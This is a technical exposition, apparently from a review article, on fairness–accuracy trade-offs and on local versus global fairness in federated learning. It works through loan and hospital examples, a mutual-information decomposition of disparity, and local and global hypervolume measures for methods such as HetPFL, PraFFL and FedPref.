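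Their more practical result is that collecting a new feature improves prediction for a group if it adds information about the outcome that the existing features don't contain. In their example, a second test lowers the disadvantaged group's error rate under a pass mark of 2 or its equivalent from 9.1% to 7.3%, again using exact rates. The loss from equal opportunity for that group falls from 2.4 points to 1.6.

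Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the difference in error rates between groups into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- **Variance** is the error that comes from training on a limited sample. If one group is poorly sampled, more records can reduce the difference.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error of a model too simple to fit the data. A more flexible model can help if the simple one suits one group better.
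- **Noise** is the error that remains even for the best possible model. Only additional features can reduce it.

On ADULT, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. False negatives and false positives both became less common, so fairness and accuracy improved together. But even unlimited data of the same kind would leave an estimated difference of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 in the false positive rate.

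Additional features might reduce the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-income women and 15.7% of high-income men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in other occupations. Chen and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the data explain managers' pay better for men than for women and that more detailed job categories could help.

These remedies apply to differences in error rates, which matter for equal opportunity and equalized odds. More records or features don't change the shares of men and women with high incomes, so they don't affect the bound for demographic parity.

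### When the recorded labels are wrong

A measured trade-off can also come entirely from wrong labels. Suppose that 80% of both men and women really repaid, but the banks wrongly recorded 20 of the 100 women as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates would be 80% for men and 60% for women, as in the loan table. A model that predicted the truth would have a demographic parity gap of zero, but it would appear to be wrong about 20% of the women when compared with the banks' records.

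Equal opportunity wouldn't reveal the faulty records. A model that reproduced them would approve every woman recorded as having repaid and refuse the 20 wrongly recorded as defaulters, so its equal opportunity gap would be zero. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so it would show a gap of 20 points. If the records were correct, however, closing that gap would cause real errors, including loans to people who couldn't repay them.

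We can't tell from the scores and labels alone which of these is true. Hardt and colleagues prove a related result, that two situations with very different explanations for a group difference can produce identical statistics for outcomes, groups and predictions. They advise checking how the target variable was defined and collected. The evidence on better data doesn't settle the question either, because Dutta and colleagues assume that the recorded labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues don't study historical bias in labels.

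A correctly recorded label can also reflect unfair treatment. ADULT's labels may accurately describe what people earned in the 1990s while including the effects of unequal pay. A model that loses accuracy when the fairness gap between groups is closed then does predict incomes less well, but predicting those incomes may be the wrong goal for a bank or an employer.

### How much of the cost comes from the training method

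Some of the lost accuracy is avoidable even on the same data. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) studied the common approach of adding a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. They trained logistic regression models on three samples of US employment data with a range of penalty weights, and compared the losses for men and women with the Pareto front, the set of best achievable combinations of the two losses. The penalised models moved well away from the front, so other models had a lower loss for at least one group without a higher loss for the other.

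Their alternative, BADR, weights each group's loss and chooses the weights that score best on a selected fairness measure. They report that it improved fairness over other methods of this kind without reducing accuracy on test data.

Their front compares men's loss with women's, whereas the fronts in the previous section compare error with a fairness gap. A model can be inefficient in the first comparison and still be a good trade-off in the second. Demographic parity may even require such a model. If a flexible model uses gender as an input and already predicts as well as possible for both groups, changing the group weights does not change its predictions or fairness gap.

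Zhao and Gordon's results contain an avoidable loss of accuracy on the second kind of front. If their model with a weight of 5 predicted "below $50,000" for a random one in eight people, regardless of its original prediction, the gap would fall from 0.032 to 0.028, the same as with a weight of 50. The overall error rate would rise to about 0.176, compared with 0.201 for the model with a weight of 50. At least 2.5 percentage points of that model's error therefore come from the training method.

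Researchers can separate avoidable accuracy losses from unavoidable ones by calculating the best possible trade-off. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Hardt and colleagues to find the minimum accuracy loss for chosen limits on unfairness within each client and overall. This minimum is a baseline for the losses that federated systems show in practice. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) sets up a similar calculation, whose answer depends on how the data are distributed among the clients.

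### Different bounds at different clients

The bound for demographic parity shows how this dependence arises. Suppose two banks have the same number of customers and the same mix of two demographic groups. At Bank 1, 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the positive label. At Bank 2, both rates are 20%. Pooling the data averages each group's rates across the two banks.

| Data | Positive-label rates | Minimum sum of error rates, gap of 0 | Minimum sum of error rates, gap of 0.05 |
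|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Bank 2 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both banks pooled | 0.25 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the two groups are equal in size, the overall error rate is half the sum of their error rates. On a plot of overall error against the gap, the bound at Bank 1 is a straight line from an error rate of 0.10 with no gap to an error rate of zero with a gap of 0.20. No model can fall below that line, however the banks train it. For the pooled data, the line runs from an error rate of 0.05 with no gap to an error rate of zero with a gap of 0.10. At Bank 2, the bound rules out no models. The three fronts can therefore lie in different places. For example, a model with an error rate of 0.06 and a gap of 0.02 is impossible at Bank 1 but not ruled out at Bank 2 or on the pooled data.

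The actual fronts also depend on how predictable the outcomes are. Bank 2 could still lose considerable accuracy by making its model fairer if its data predicted repayment much better for one group, as in the earlier example with equal repayment rates.

The pooled bound isn't always the average of the banks' bounds. If Bank 2's rates were 10% for the first group and 30% for the second, each bank's bound would be 0.20, but both pooled rates would be 20%, so the pooled bound would be zero. A perfect model would then have no gap on the pooled data but a 20-point gap at each bank.

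The opposite can happen when the banks serve different mixes of the two groups. Suppose 40% of each group has the positive label at the first bank and 10% at the second, so both banks have a bound of zero. If the first group makes up 80% of customers at the first bank and 20% at the second, the pooled rates are 34% and 16%, and the pooled bound is 0.18.

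## Fairness within each client and fairness across all clients

In the last example, a perfect model would treat the two groups alike at each bank but have a demographic parity gap of 18 percentage points on the pooled data. In *FairFed*, Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) call fairness on a single client's data local and fairness on all clients' pooled data global. The two agree when every client's data follow the same distribution but can differ greatly otherwise.

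### Three loan models

Hamman and Dutta use three simple lending models to show how far local and global fairness can diverge. The table covers two hypothetical banks with 100 applicants each.

| Model | Bank 1 approves | Bank 2 approves | Gap at each bank | Gap on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only men at both banks | 50 of 50 men, 0 of 50 women | 50 of 50 men, 0 of 50 women | 100 points | 100 points |
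| Approve everyone at Bank 1 and nobody at Bank 2 | 90 of 90 men, 10 of 10 women | 0 of 10 men, 0 of 90 women | 0 | 80 points |
| Approve men at Bank 1 and women at Bank 2 | 50 of 50 men, 0 of 50 women | 0 of 50 men, 50 of 50 women | 100 points | 0 |

If both banks approve only men, lending is unfair within each bank and across the two combined. If Bank 1 approves everyone and Bank 2 approves nobody, each bank treats men and women equally. But 90% of men apply to Bank 1 and 90% of women apply to Bank 2, so 90% of men and only 10% of women get a loan. If Bank 1 instead approves only men and Bank 2 only women, each bank is as unfair as it can be, yet men and women overall get loans at the same rate.

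### How local gaps combine

Let mₖ and fₖ be the approval rates for men and women at bank *k*. Let wₖ be the share of all male applicants who apply to that bank, and vₖ the share of all female applicants who do. The pooled approval rate for men is Σₖ wₖmₖ, and for women it is Σₖ vₖfₖ. The difference between them splits into two sums:

Σₖ wₖmₖ − Σₖ vₖfₖ = Σₖ wₖ(mₖ − fₖ) + Σₖ (wₖ − vₖ)fₖ

The sum on the left averages the local gaps and keeps their signs, so a gap in favour of men at one bank can cancel a gap in favour of women at another. The sum on the right depends on where people apply, and is positive if men apply more often than women to the banks that approve more people.

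With two banks that each treat men and women equally, only the effect of where people apply remains. If q₁ and q₂ are the banks' approval rates, the pooled gap is

|w₁ − v₁| × |q₁ − q₂|

When Bank 1 approves everyone and Bank 2 nobody, the pooled gap is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points. If the two banks instead approved 50% and 45% of applicants, the gap would be only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Locally fair banks therefore produce a large global gap only if men and women apply to different banks and those banks approve very different shares of applicants.

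Ezzeldin and colleagues use a similar sum to calculate the global gap without pooling the records. Each client computes its own contribution, and a secure aggregation protocol reveals only the total to the server. For equal opportunity, the weights count only people with the positive outcome, so they depend on how the men and women who would repay are distributed among the banks.

### Disparity as information

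Hamman and Dutta measure disparity as the mutual information between a decision and the applicant's group, which is how much knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group. Suppose there are 200 applicants, half men and half women. Before the decision is known, the uncertainty about an applicant's gender is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If 90 of the 100 approved applicants are men and 90 of the 100 refused applicants are women, knowing the decision reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.53 bits.

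Let Z be the applicant's gender and Ŷ the model's decision. Global disparity is

I(Z; Ŷ) = Σ Pr(z, ŷ) log₂ [Pr(z, ŷ) / (Pr(z) Pr(ŷ))]

where the sum runs over every combination of gender and decision. It is zero exactly when the pooled demographic parity gap is zero.

Local disparity is the same quantity for someone who already knows which client the applicant used. With S for the client, it is the average of the clients' own values, weighted by their shares of the records:

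I(Z; Ŷ | S) = Σₛ Pr(s) I(Z; Ŷ | S = s)

This average is zero exactly when no client has a gap. Gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, because mutual information is never negative and doesn't depend on which group has the advantage.

The values look small even for substantial gaps. In a population that is 33% women, approving 26% of men and 8% of women gives a mutual information of about 0.036 bits. Hamman and Dutta prove a general limit, where α is the share of one group:

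demographic parity gap ≤ √(0.5 × I(Z; Ŷ)) / (2α(1 − α))

For 0.036 bits and α = 0.33, the gap can be at most about 30 percentage points.

Mutual information also depends on the mix of groups. The same approval rates of 26% and 8% give only 0.014 bits at a client where 10% of applicants are women. A client with no women has a disparity of zero, although its demographic parity gap is undefined. Local disparity in bits can therefore fall when the clients' populations become more uneven, even if each group's approval rate stays the same.

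### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta then divide the information into parts, using a method called partial information decomposition. None of the parts can be negative.

- **Unique disparity** is information about gender that the decision carries and the client's identity does not.
- **Redundant disparity** is information about gender that the decision and the client's identity both carry.
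- **Masked disparity** is information about gender that appears only when the decision and the client are known together.

Global and local disparity share the unique part and differ in the other:

Global disparity: I(Z; Ŷ) = unique + redundant

Local disparity: I(Z; Ŷ | S) = unique + masked

Each of the three loan models has only one kind of disparity.

| Model | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
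|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only men at both banks | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve everyone at Bank 1 and nobody at Bank 2 | 0 | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Approve men at Bank 1 and women at Bank 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the banks approve only men, the decision reveals the applicant's gender and the bank's name adds nothing. If Bank 1 approves everyone and Bank 2 approves nobody, the decision and the bank's name give the same information. If Bank 1 approves men and Bank 2 approves women, neither the decision nor the bank's name alone gives any clue to the applicant's gender, but together they determine it.

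For mixed cases, Hamman and Dutta define the unique disparity as the lowest local disparity among all hypothetical populations that match the actual one in approval rates for men and women and in the gender mix at each client. Subtracting it from the global disparity gives the redundant disparity, and subtracting it from the local disparity gives the masked disparity.

### When one kind of fairness implies the other

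Four theorems follow from the two equations:

1. If a model has redundant disparity, it is globally unfair even when its local disparity is zero.
2. If a model has masked disparity, it is locally unfair even when its global disparity is zero.
3. When local disparity is zero, global disparity is zero if and only if redundant disparity is zero.
4. When masked disparity is zero, local disparity can't exceed global disparity, so a globally fair model is also locally fair.

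Local disparity is the sum of the unique and masked parts, so if it is zero, both parts must be zero and global disparity consists only of the redundant part. Similarly, if global disparity is zero, the unique and redundant parts are both zero and local disparity consists only of the masked part.

Hamman and Dutta word the fourth theorem more strongly, stating that local disparity is always below global disparity if *and only if* masked disparity is zero. Their results include a counterexample, a model whose local disparity (0.0262 bits) is below its global disparity (0.0342 bits) even though its masked disparity is 0.0262 bits, not zero. Local disparity is below global disparity whenever the masked part is smaller than the redundant part, as the two equations imply.

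Local fairness is sufficient for global fairness when the groups are spread evenly, meaning that every client has the same proportion of men and women. The client's identity then carries no information about gender, so redundant disparity, which is the information about gender that the decision and the client's identity both carry, is zero. The earlier formula for the pooled gap gives the same result. With an even spread, wₖ equals vₖ at every bank, so the sum that depends on where people apply disappears, and the pooled gap is zero if every local gap is zero.

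Global fairness doesn't guarantee local fairness, even when groups are spread evenly across clients. The model that approves men at Bank 1 and women at Bank 2 is fair globally but not locally, although both banks have equal numbers of men and women. Global fairness does guarantee local fairness if, once the decision is known, knowing the client gives no further information about the applicant's gender.

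Clients usually can't change who their customers are, but they could all aim for the same approval rate, which makes a locally fair model globally fair as well. Hamman and Dutta point out that this may reduce accuracy, since a bank whose customers repay more often would have to approve the same share as the others.

The theorems describe a given model on given data. All three parts can change with the model's decisions, so the theorems don't predict what happens to the redundant or masked part when the clients train a fairer model.

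### The decomposition on ADULT

Hamman and Dutta tested the decomposition by training a small neural network on ADULT with FedAvg, using gender as the sensitive attribute. They split the data between two clients in three ways. They then repeated the training with a local fairness penalty, which adds a term for each client's own demographic parity gap to its training loss. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.1 to keep accuracy similar. All values in the table are in bits.

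| Split between the clients | Fairness penalty | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gender mix at both | No | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| Same gender mix at both | Yes | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0 | 0 |
| One client 90% women, the other 90% men | No | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| One client 90% women, the other 90% men | Yes | 0.0110 | 0.0626 | 0 | 0.0626 | 0.0110 |
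| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | No | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | Yes | 0.0935 | 0.0418 | 0.0053 | 0.0365 | 0.0882 |

With the same gender mix at both clients, all the disparity is unique, and the penalty reduces both local and global disparity by 83%. When one client is mostly women and the other mostly men, almost all the disparity is global. The penalty then increases global disparity by 45%, and local disparity also rises, though from a very low level. The penalty acts on the gap inside each client but does not bring the two clients' rates of positive predictions together, which a locally fair model would need to become globally fair.

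The split by both income and gender is an extreme case. At one client, most men have high incomes and most women have low ones, so an accurate model favours men. At the other, an accurate model favours women. These opposite gaps largely cancel in the pooled data, so local disparity is more than five times global disparity. The penalty lowers local disparity by 47% but raises global disparity by 32%. Hamman and Dutta write that the penalty "exacerbated disparities" on both uneven splits, but on this one it worsened only global disparity.

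These results come from one dataset and one penalty weight, with no range reported over repeated runs. They show that a local penalty can increase global disparity, but not how often it does.

In another experiment, Hamman and Dutta gave two clients of equal size different shares of women. Women make up about 33% of the data overall, so lowering the share at one client raises it at the other.

| Women at the first client | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
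|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0262 | 0.0342 | 0 | 0.0342 | 0.0262 |
| 20% | 0.0336 | 0.0364 | 0.0064 | 0.0301 | 0.0273 |
| 33% (even spread) | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0368 | 0.0413 | 0.0023 | 0.0390 | 0.0345 |
| 66% | 0.0185 | 0.0325 | 0 | 0.0325 | 0.0185 |

The unique part falls quickly as the split becomes uneven, but the totals change much less. With 10% women at the first client, unique disparity is zero, but local and global disparity are still large. A unique disparity of zero means only that a hypothetical population with the same approval rates by gender and the same mix at each client could have no local disparity, not that the local and global gaps have separate causes. In the row with 66% women, the other client has almost no women and so adds almost nothing to local disparity, which helps explain the low figure of 0.0185.

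Hamman and Dutta also varied how strongly the split concentrated high-earning men and low-earning women at one client. From the weakest to the strongest concentration, masked disparity rose from 0.0063 to 0.1644 bits and global disparity fell from 0.0373 to 0.0149 bits. Accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%, so accuracy on the pooled data would not have revealed the rise in masked disparity. With five and ten clients, the three kinds of disparity followed similar patterns.

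### Methods that target one level

Other experiments confirm that improving fairness at one level can leave a large gap at the other. In *LoGoFair*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided ADULT among five clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, which gave the clients very different gender mixes. They compared FedAvg with FCFL, a method for local fairness, and FedFB, a method for global fairness. The local figure here is the largest demographic parity gap at any client.

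| Method | Local gap | Global gap |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.192 | 0.176 |
| FCFL (targets local fairness) | 0.083 | 0.148 |
| FedFB (targets global fairness) | 0.117 | 0.077 |

FCFL more than halved the worst local gap but reduced the global gap by only 16%. FedFB reduced the worst local gap by 39% and more than halved the global gap. With a Dirichlet parameter of 100, where the clients have similar gender mixes, the worst local and global gaps were closer together, at 0.061 and 0.090 for FCFL and 0.090 and 0.079 for FedFB.

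Enforcing global fairness can also worsen local fairness. Duan and colleagues tested this on US census data with the 50 states as clients, predicting who has public health insurance. When they enforced only global equal opportunity between white and non-white people, the global gap fell from 0.062 to 0.001, but the average gap within states rose from 0.103 to 0.163. On ADULT, by contrast, enforcing only local demographic parity also reduced the global gap, from 0.226 to 0.023. The effect therefore depends on the data and how they are divided. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) addresses this problem by reducing both kinds of disparity during training.

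### The case for local fairness

The main argument for local fairness is that clients make the decisions. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts which COVID-19 patients are likely to die. Its hospitals serve different populations, and each one uses the model on its own patients. A patient treated unfairly at one hospital gains nothing if another hospital makes the opposite error, just as a woman whom Bank 1 refuses because of her gender gains nothing when Bank 2 does the same to men.

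Individual clients can also have legal duties. In a letter about its rule on discrimination in health care, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains that a "covered entity", such as a hospital, must not discriminate through the tools it uses to support decisions about patients. Under that rule, a hospital could not defend its own discrimination by pointing to equal treatment across a wider network.

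Local fairness is also easier to check in one respect, because a client can measure its own gap without sharing data. But a client with very few members of a group can't estimate the gap reliably, and one with no members can't calculate it at all. In that case, Ezzeldin and colleagues use the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy instead.

### The case for global fairness

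Global fairness matters because treating people equally within each client can still produce very unequal outcomes overall. Hamman and Dutta note that one hospital may serve mainly White patients and another mainly Black patients. If the model recommends treatment much more often at the first hospital, Black patients receive less treatment overall, even if neither hospital treats its own patients differently by race. Measuring fairness only within each hospital would not reveal this gap. Ezzeldin and colleagues therefore regard fairness on the pooled data as the "end-goal" of fair federated learning.

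The argument for fairness across all clients is strongest when one organisation is responsible for everyone the clients serve. A hospital network can move resources between its hospitals and can reasonably be expected to answer for differences across its whole population. Three competing banks have no common management, and none of them controls where men and women apply. A regulator might still care about the pooled gap, but it would be hard to say which bank should correct it. The pooled gap may also reflect real differences in repayment rates between the banks' customers.

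Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *FedFACT* that a hospital network needs global fairness to improve results for disadvantaged groups, and local fairness because each hospital uses the model and has its own legal obligations. Duan and colleagues go further and write that the network is "legally required" to be fair to everyone it serves, but they cite a US bill that never became law. GovInfo's *Health Equity and Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) records the bill's introduction in the House and referral to committees, and ProPublica's *H.R.7585* (2022) dates its last major action to June 29, 2022.

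Recent changes in US regulation also make it risky to assume that the law requires equal approval rates at either level. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule to stop using disparate impact in enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact means identifying discrimination from unequal effects on different groups, without proof of intent. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar change for health care under Title VI, the US law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A demographic parity gap is evidence of unequal effects, so both regulators now give it less weight on its own, whether it appears at one client or in the pooled data.

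## What local and global hypervolume measure

A set of models can offer good trade-offs at every bank and poor ones on the banks' pooled data, so researchers calculate hypervolume both on each client's own data (local hypervolume) and on the pooled data of all clients (global hypervolume). Ye and colleagues use both measures to compare PraFFL with other methods. Ye and Tang use them to test HetPFL, a later method that also builds a set of shared models for the pooled population.

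### The evaluation procedure

Both methods give each client a hypernetwork, a small network that takes a preference vector and outputs the parameters of a model. A preference vector is a pair of positive numbers that sum to one, such as (0.7, 0.3), and it sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The evaluation of HetPFL works as follows:

1. Set aside test data (30% of the records in the three real datasets).
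2. Generate 1,000 models for each client from that client's own hypernetwork.
3. Test each model on the client's data and record its error rate and demographic parity gap.
4. Calculate the hypervolume of the client's 1,000 results, with (1, 1) as the reference point.
5. Combine the clients' hypervolumes into one local score.
6. Merge the clients' hypernetworks into one, generate 1,000 shared models from it, test them on the pooled data and calculate the global hypervolume.
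7. Average each score over three training runs.

Let K be the number of clients, Sₖ the models of client *k*, Dₖ its test data, and G the set of shared models. If step 5 is a simple average, the two scores are

Local hypervolume = (1/K) Σₖ H(Sₖ tested on Dₖ)

Global hypervolume = H(G tested on all the Dₖ together)

Ye and Tang state that their results are averages over three runs, but they don't specify how they combine the clients' scores. A simple average is the most natural reading, because their training objectives also weight all clients equally. Weighting by the number of records would give a different local score whenever clients of different sizes have different hypervolumes.

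HetPFL measures local hypervolume on personalised models and global hypervolume on shared ones, so the difference between the two scores reflects a change of models as well as data. PraFFL has no step that merges the hypernetworks. Ye and colleagues define PraFFL's global hypervolume as the score on the global dataset, but the definition does not specify whose models they test.

The two papers also label the same scores differently. Ye and colleagues report four local scores for LFT+Ensemble, which trains fair models separately and combines them. Ye and Tang report the same four numbers as the global scores of LFT+FedAvg, which averages the models during training. The labels in at least one of the papers must be wrong.

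A high local hypervolume means that clients can, on average, find good trade-offs for their own populations. This matters to competing banks that each choose their own model. A high global hypervolume means that one shared set of models offers good trade-offs for the combined population, which matters more to a hospital network that uses the same model everywhere.

### Two loan models with opposite scores

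Two of the earlier loan models show how far apart the scores can be. To isolate the effect of fairness, assume that both models predict repayment without error, so the applicants they approve are exactly those who would repay. The first model approves everyone at Bank 1 and nobody at Bank 2. The second approves only men at Bank 1 and only women at Bank 2.

Relative to the reference point (1, 1), a single model with error rate e and gap d has a hypervolume of (1 − e)(1 − d). If the model makes no errors, its hypervolume is 1 − d.

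| Model | Gap at each bank | Pooled gap | Local hypervolume | Global hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone at Bank 1 and nobody at Bank 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Approve men at Bank 1 and women at Bank 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ye and colleagues' measure of the gap is half as large here, so using it would change the 0.2 in the table to 0.6 and the 0 to 0.5.

Each score in the table is for one model, and a set of several models can score considerably higher. In the population where everyone at Bank 1 would repay and nobody at Bank 2 would, refusing one man who would repay narrows the pooled gap by 1 percentage point and raises the pooled error rate by half a point. After 80 such refusals, the gap is zero and the error rate is 40%. A set containing all the trade-offs from the error-free model to this one has a global hypervolume of about 0.84, compared with 0.2 for the error-free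 model alone. No set can score higher, because of the error bound for demographic parity.

In the other population, where only men would repay at Bank 1 and only women at Bank 2, the same calculation gives a maximum local hypervolume of 0.75. The maximum therefore depends on the population and on whether hypervolume is measured locally or globally. A global score of 0.80 would be close to the maximum in one of these populations but well below it in the other, where a score of 1 is possible. For the same reason, a method that scores 0.80 globally and 0.74 locally hasn't necessarily done better on the pooled data than at the individual banks.

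### Why the global score is not an average of the local ones

In both loan examples, the two banks have identical local scores, but the global score is very different because gaps can cancel or add up when the data are pooled.

Larger clients have more influence on the global score, even when there are no gaps. Suppose a shared model makes errors for 10% of applicants at the banks with 6,000 and 3,000 records and for 40% at the bank with 1,000. If the model has no gap at any bank or in the pooled data, the local hypervolumes are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, with a simple average of 0.80. The pooled error rate is 13%, so the global hypervolume is 0.87.

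The best model can also differ from client to client. For example, two banks of equal size, with the same mix of men and women, might share models X and Y, neither of which has a gap at either bank. X is wrong for 10% of applicants at Bank 1 and 50% at Bank 2, and Y is wrong for 50% at Bank 1 and 10% at Bank 2. Each bank has a local hypervolume of 0.90, from X at Bank 1 and Y at Bank 2. On the pooled data both models have an error rate of 30%, so the global hypervolume is 0.70.

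If Bank 1 used X and Bank 2 used Y, the error rate across all applicants would be 10%, and this combination would have a hypervolume of 0.90. HetPFL's global score can't show this benefit because it uses the same model at every client. Its local score wouldn't reveal a pooled gap created by the personalised models either. A hospital network that uses personalised models would need another measurement. For each preference, it could apply each hospital's model to that hospital's own patients, then calculate the error rate and gap over all patients together.

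A shared preference vector wouldn't guarantee similar treatment, because the same vector can produce different error rates and gaps at different hospitals. In *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning*, Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry describe aligning local Pareto fronts as a challenge for methods in which each client searches for its own front.

HetPFL's training objective only partly matches the global score. Its fairness loss measures whether predictions vary with the sensitive attribute, relative to each client's own averages, and the objective for the shared models averages these losses over clients. A model that approves everyone at Bank 1 and nobody at Bank 2 has a fairness loss of zero because decisions within each bank never vary, but its pooled gap is 80 points. Training could therefore leave this kind of unfairness uncorrected, and it would show up only in evaluation, as a lower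 global hypervolume.

### What the average over clients hides

An average local hypervolume can be high even if one client has no good model. The table compares two hypothetical methods at the three banks.

| Method | Bank with 6,000 records | Bank with 3,000 | Bank with 1,000 | Simple average | Weighted by records | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even results | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
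| Uneven results | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 |

The uneven method has a higher simple average and a larger lead on the weighted average, but the smallest bank would be much better off with the other method. With more clients, a failure at one of them is even harder to see in the average. If one client's hypervolume falls by 0.30, the simple average falls by 0.10 with three clients and by only 0.001 with 300. Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would reveal the failure with little extra work.

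The global score doesn't solve this. A small bank contributes few records to the pooled data, so a model can fail there and still have a low pooled error rate.

### Noise at small clients

The lowest score is less reliable when clients are small, because chance alone produces gaps in small samples. For example, a perfectly fair model might give every man and every woman a 50% chance of approval. If the test data contain 500 people from each group, the measured gap in approval rates averages about 2.5 percentage points. With 50 from each group it averages 8 points, and with 10 it averages 18.

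These errors don't average out across clients because the demographic parity gap is an absolute value, so chance differences in favour of either men or women increase it. For a single fair model, noise therefore lowers the local hypervolume. Pooled data are less noisy because each group is larger, so a fair model's global score can be higher than its local score because of noise alone.

With many models, noise can instead raise the hypervolume, because the luckiest results count most toward it. Suppose every model has a true error rate of 0.20 and a true gap of 0.10, but the measured gap is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. One model has an expected hypervolume of 0.72. If the errors are independent, two such models have an expected hypervolume of 0.74 and ten have 0.76, although the extra models are no better. A client's 1,000 models are tested on the same people, so their errors are not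 independent and the real effect is smaller. Still, a client that chose the luckiest model would probably find a larger gap among its next applicants.

The risk varies by dataset in Ye and Tang's main experiments. On COMPAS, two equal clients would each have about 1,080 test records. Even with groups of equal size, and with half of each group receiving a positive prediction, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The test with 300 clients is more doubtful. If Ye and Tang divided SYNTHETIC's 5,000 samples among the clients, each would hold about 17. Even if a client used all its data for testing, the measured gap of a fair model would average roughly 20 points.

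### The privacy cost of pooled evaluation

Local evaluation requires little sharing, because each client can calculate its own hypervolume and send the server a single number. The server can't derive the global score from these numbers, because that score depends on how each shared model performs on the combined population, broken down by group. Ezzeldin and colleagues note that reducing group bias typically requires central access to the sensitive attribute of every record.

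Evaluation can avoid that by using counts. Each client tests the 1,000 shared models and reports how many errors each model made and how many men and how many women it approved. The client also reports how many men and women are in its test data, for a total of 3,002 numbers. The server adds up the clients' counts, calculates each model's pooled error rate and gap, and then computes the hypervolume.

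Secure aggregation would hide each client's counts from the server, but it does little to protect two clients from each other if both see the results, because either can subtract its own counts to find the other's. Ye and Tang use two clients for both ADULT and COMPAS.

Alternatively, the server can keep its own test data. Hartmann and colleagues discuss a method that uses such data to judge how much each client contributes to goals like fairness. They warn that the server's dataset may violate clients' privacy requirements and makes the method vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts misleading records.

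Building the shared models can expose more personal information than testing them. After the last training round of HetPFL, clients send the server their hypernetworks and each record's latent features, which are four numbers that the shared part of the model calculates from a person's details. Ye and Tang describe sending only latent features as common practice for reducing privacy concerns. But the loss that the server minimises also depends on each person's true outcome and sensitive attribute, so under the method as written the server would need those too.

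### The hypervolume of all clients' solutions together

Researchers can also put every client's models into one set and calculate a single hypervolume. *FedPref* (2025) does this for clients that work on the same problem but give its objectives different weights. Each of its 20 clients trains one model for its own preferences, and the combined hypervolume measures how well the 20 models cover the possible trade-offs. *Introducing FedPref*, an earlier paper on the same algorithm by Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, measured only how well each client's model met that client's preferences and left the analysis of the whole set to future work.

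| Quantity | Models | Data | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local hypervolume | Each client's own set | That client's data | Clients can, on average, find good trade-offs for their own populations |
| Global hypervolume | One shared set | Pooled data | The shared models offer good trade-offs for the combined population |
| Combined hypervolume | All clients' models together | The same problem for all | The clients have jointly found a good range of trade-offs |

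The combined hypervolume can conflict sharply with the average result for clients. *FedPref* reports the results below for a simulated mining cart with three objectives, where the clients had fairly similar preferences. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Average client score | Combined hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −2.47 | 92 |
| FedPref with a final round of local training | −2.53 | 196 |
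| Clients training alone | −3.61 | 201 |

FedAvg had the best average client score of the ten methods and variants tested, but less than half the combined hypervolume of clients that trained alone. It gives every client the same model, so it can satisfy clients with similar preferences but offers almost no choice of trade-offs. The difference in hypervolume is also larger relative to the standard deviations than the difference in client scores. The average scores of FedAvg and clients training alone differ by 1.1, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 2.2, while their hypervolumes differ by 109, with standard deviations of 59 and 12.

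Hypervolume alone doesn't show how many different trade-offs the clients found, so *FedPref* also reports the number of solutions on the front, the distances between them, and how close they are to the best solutions from all the experiments. In a treasure-hunting task with ten possible optimal solutions, FedPref's clients found eight on average when their preferences were as different as possible, while FedAvg's found one. In other tasks, methods that share a model appeared to find more solutions, but *FedPref* attributes this mainly to random variation in testing, which can make one model tested by 20 clients look like several.

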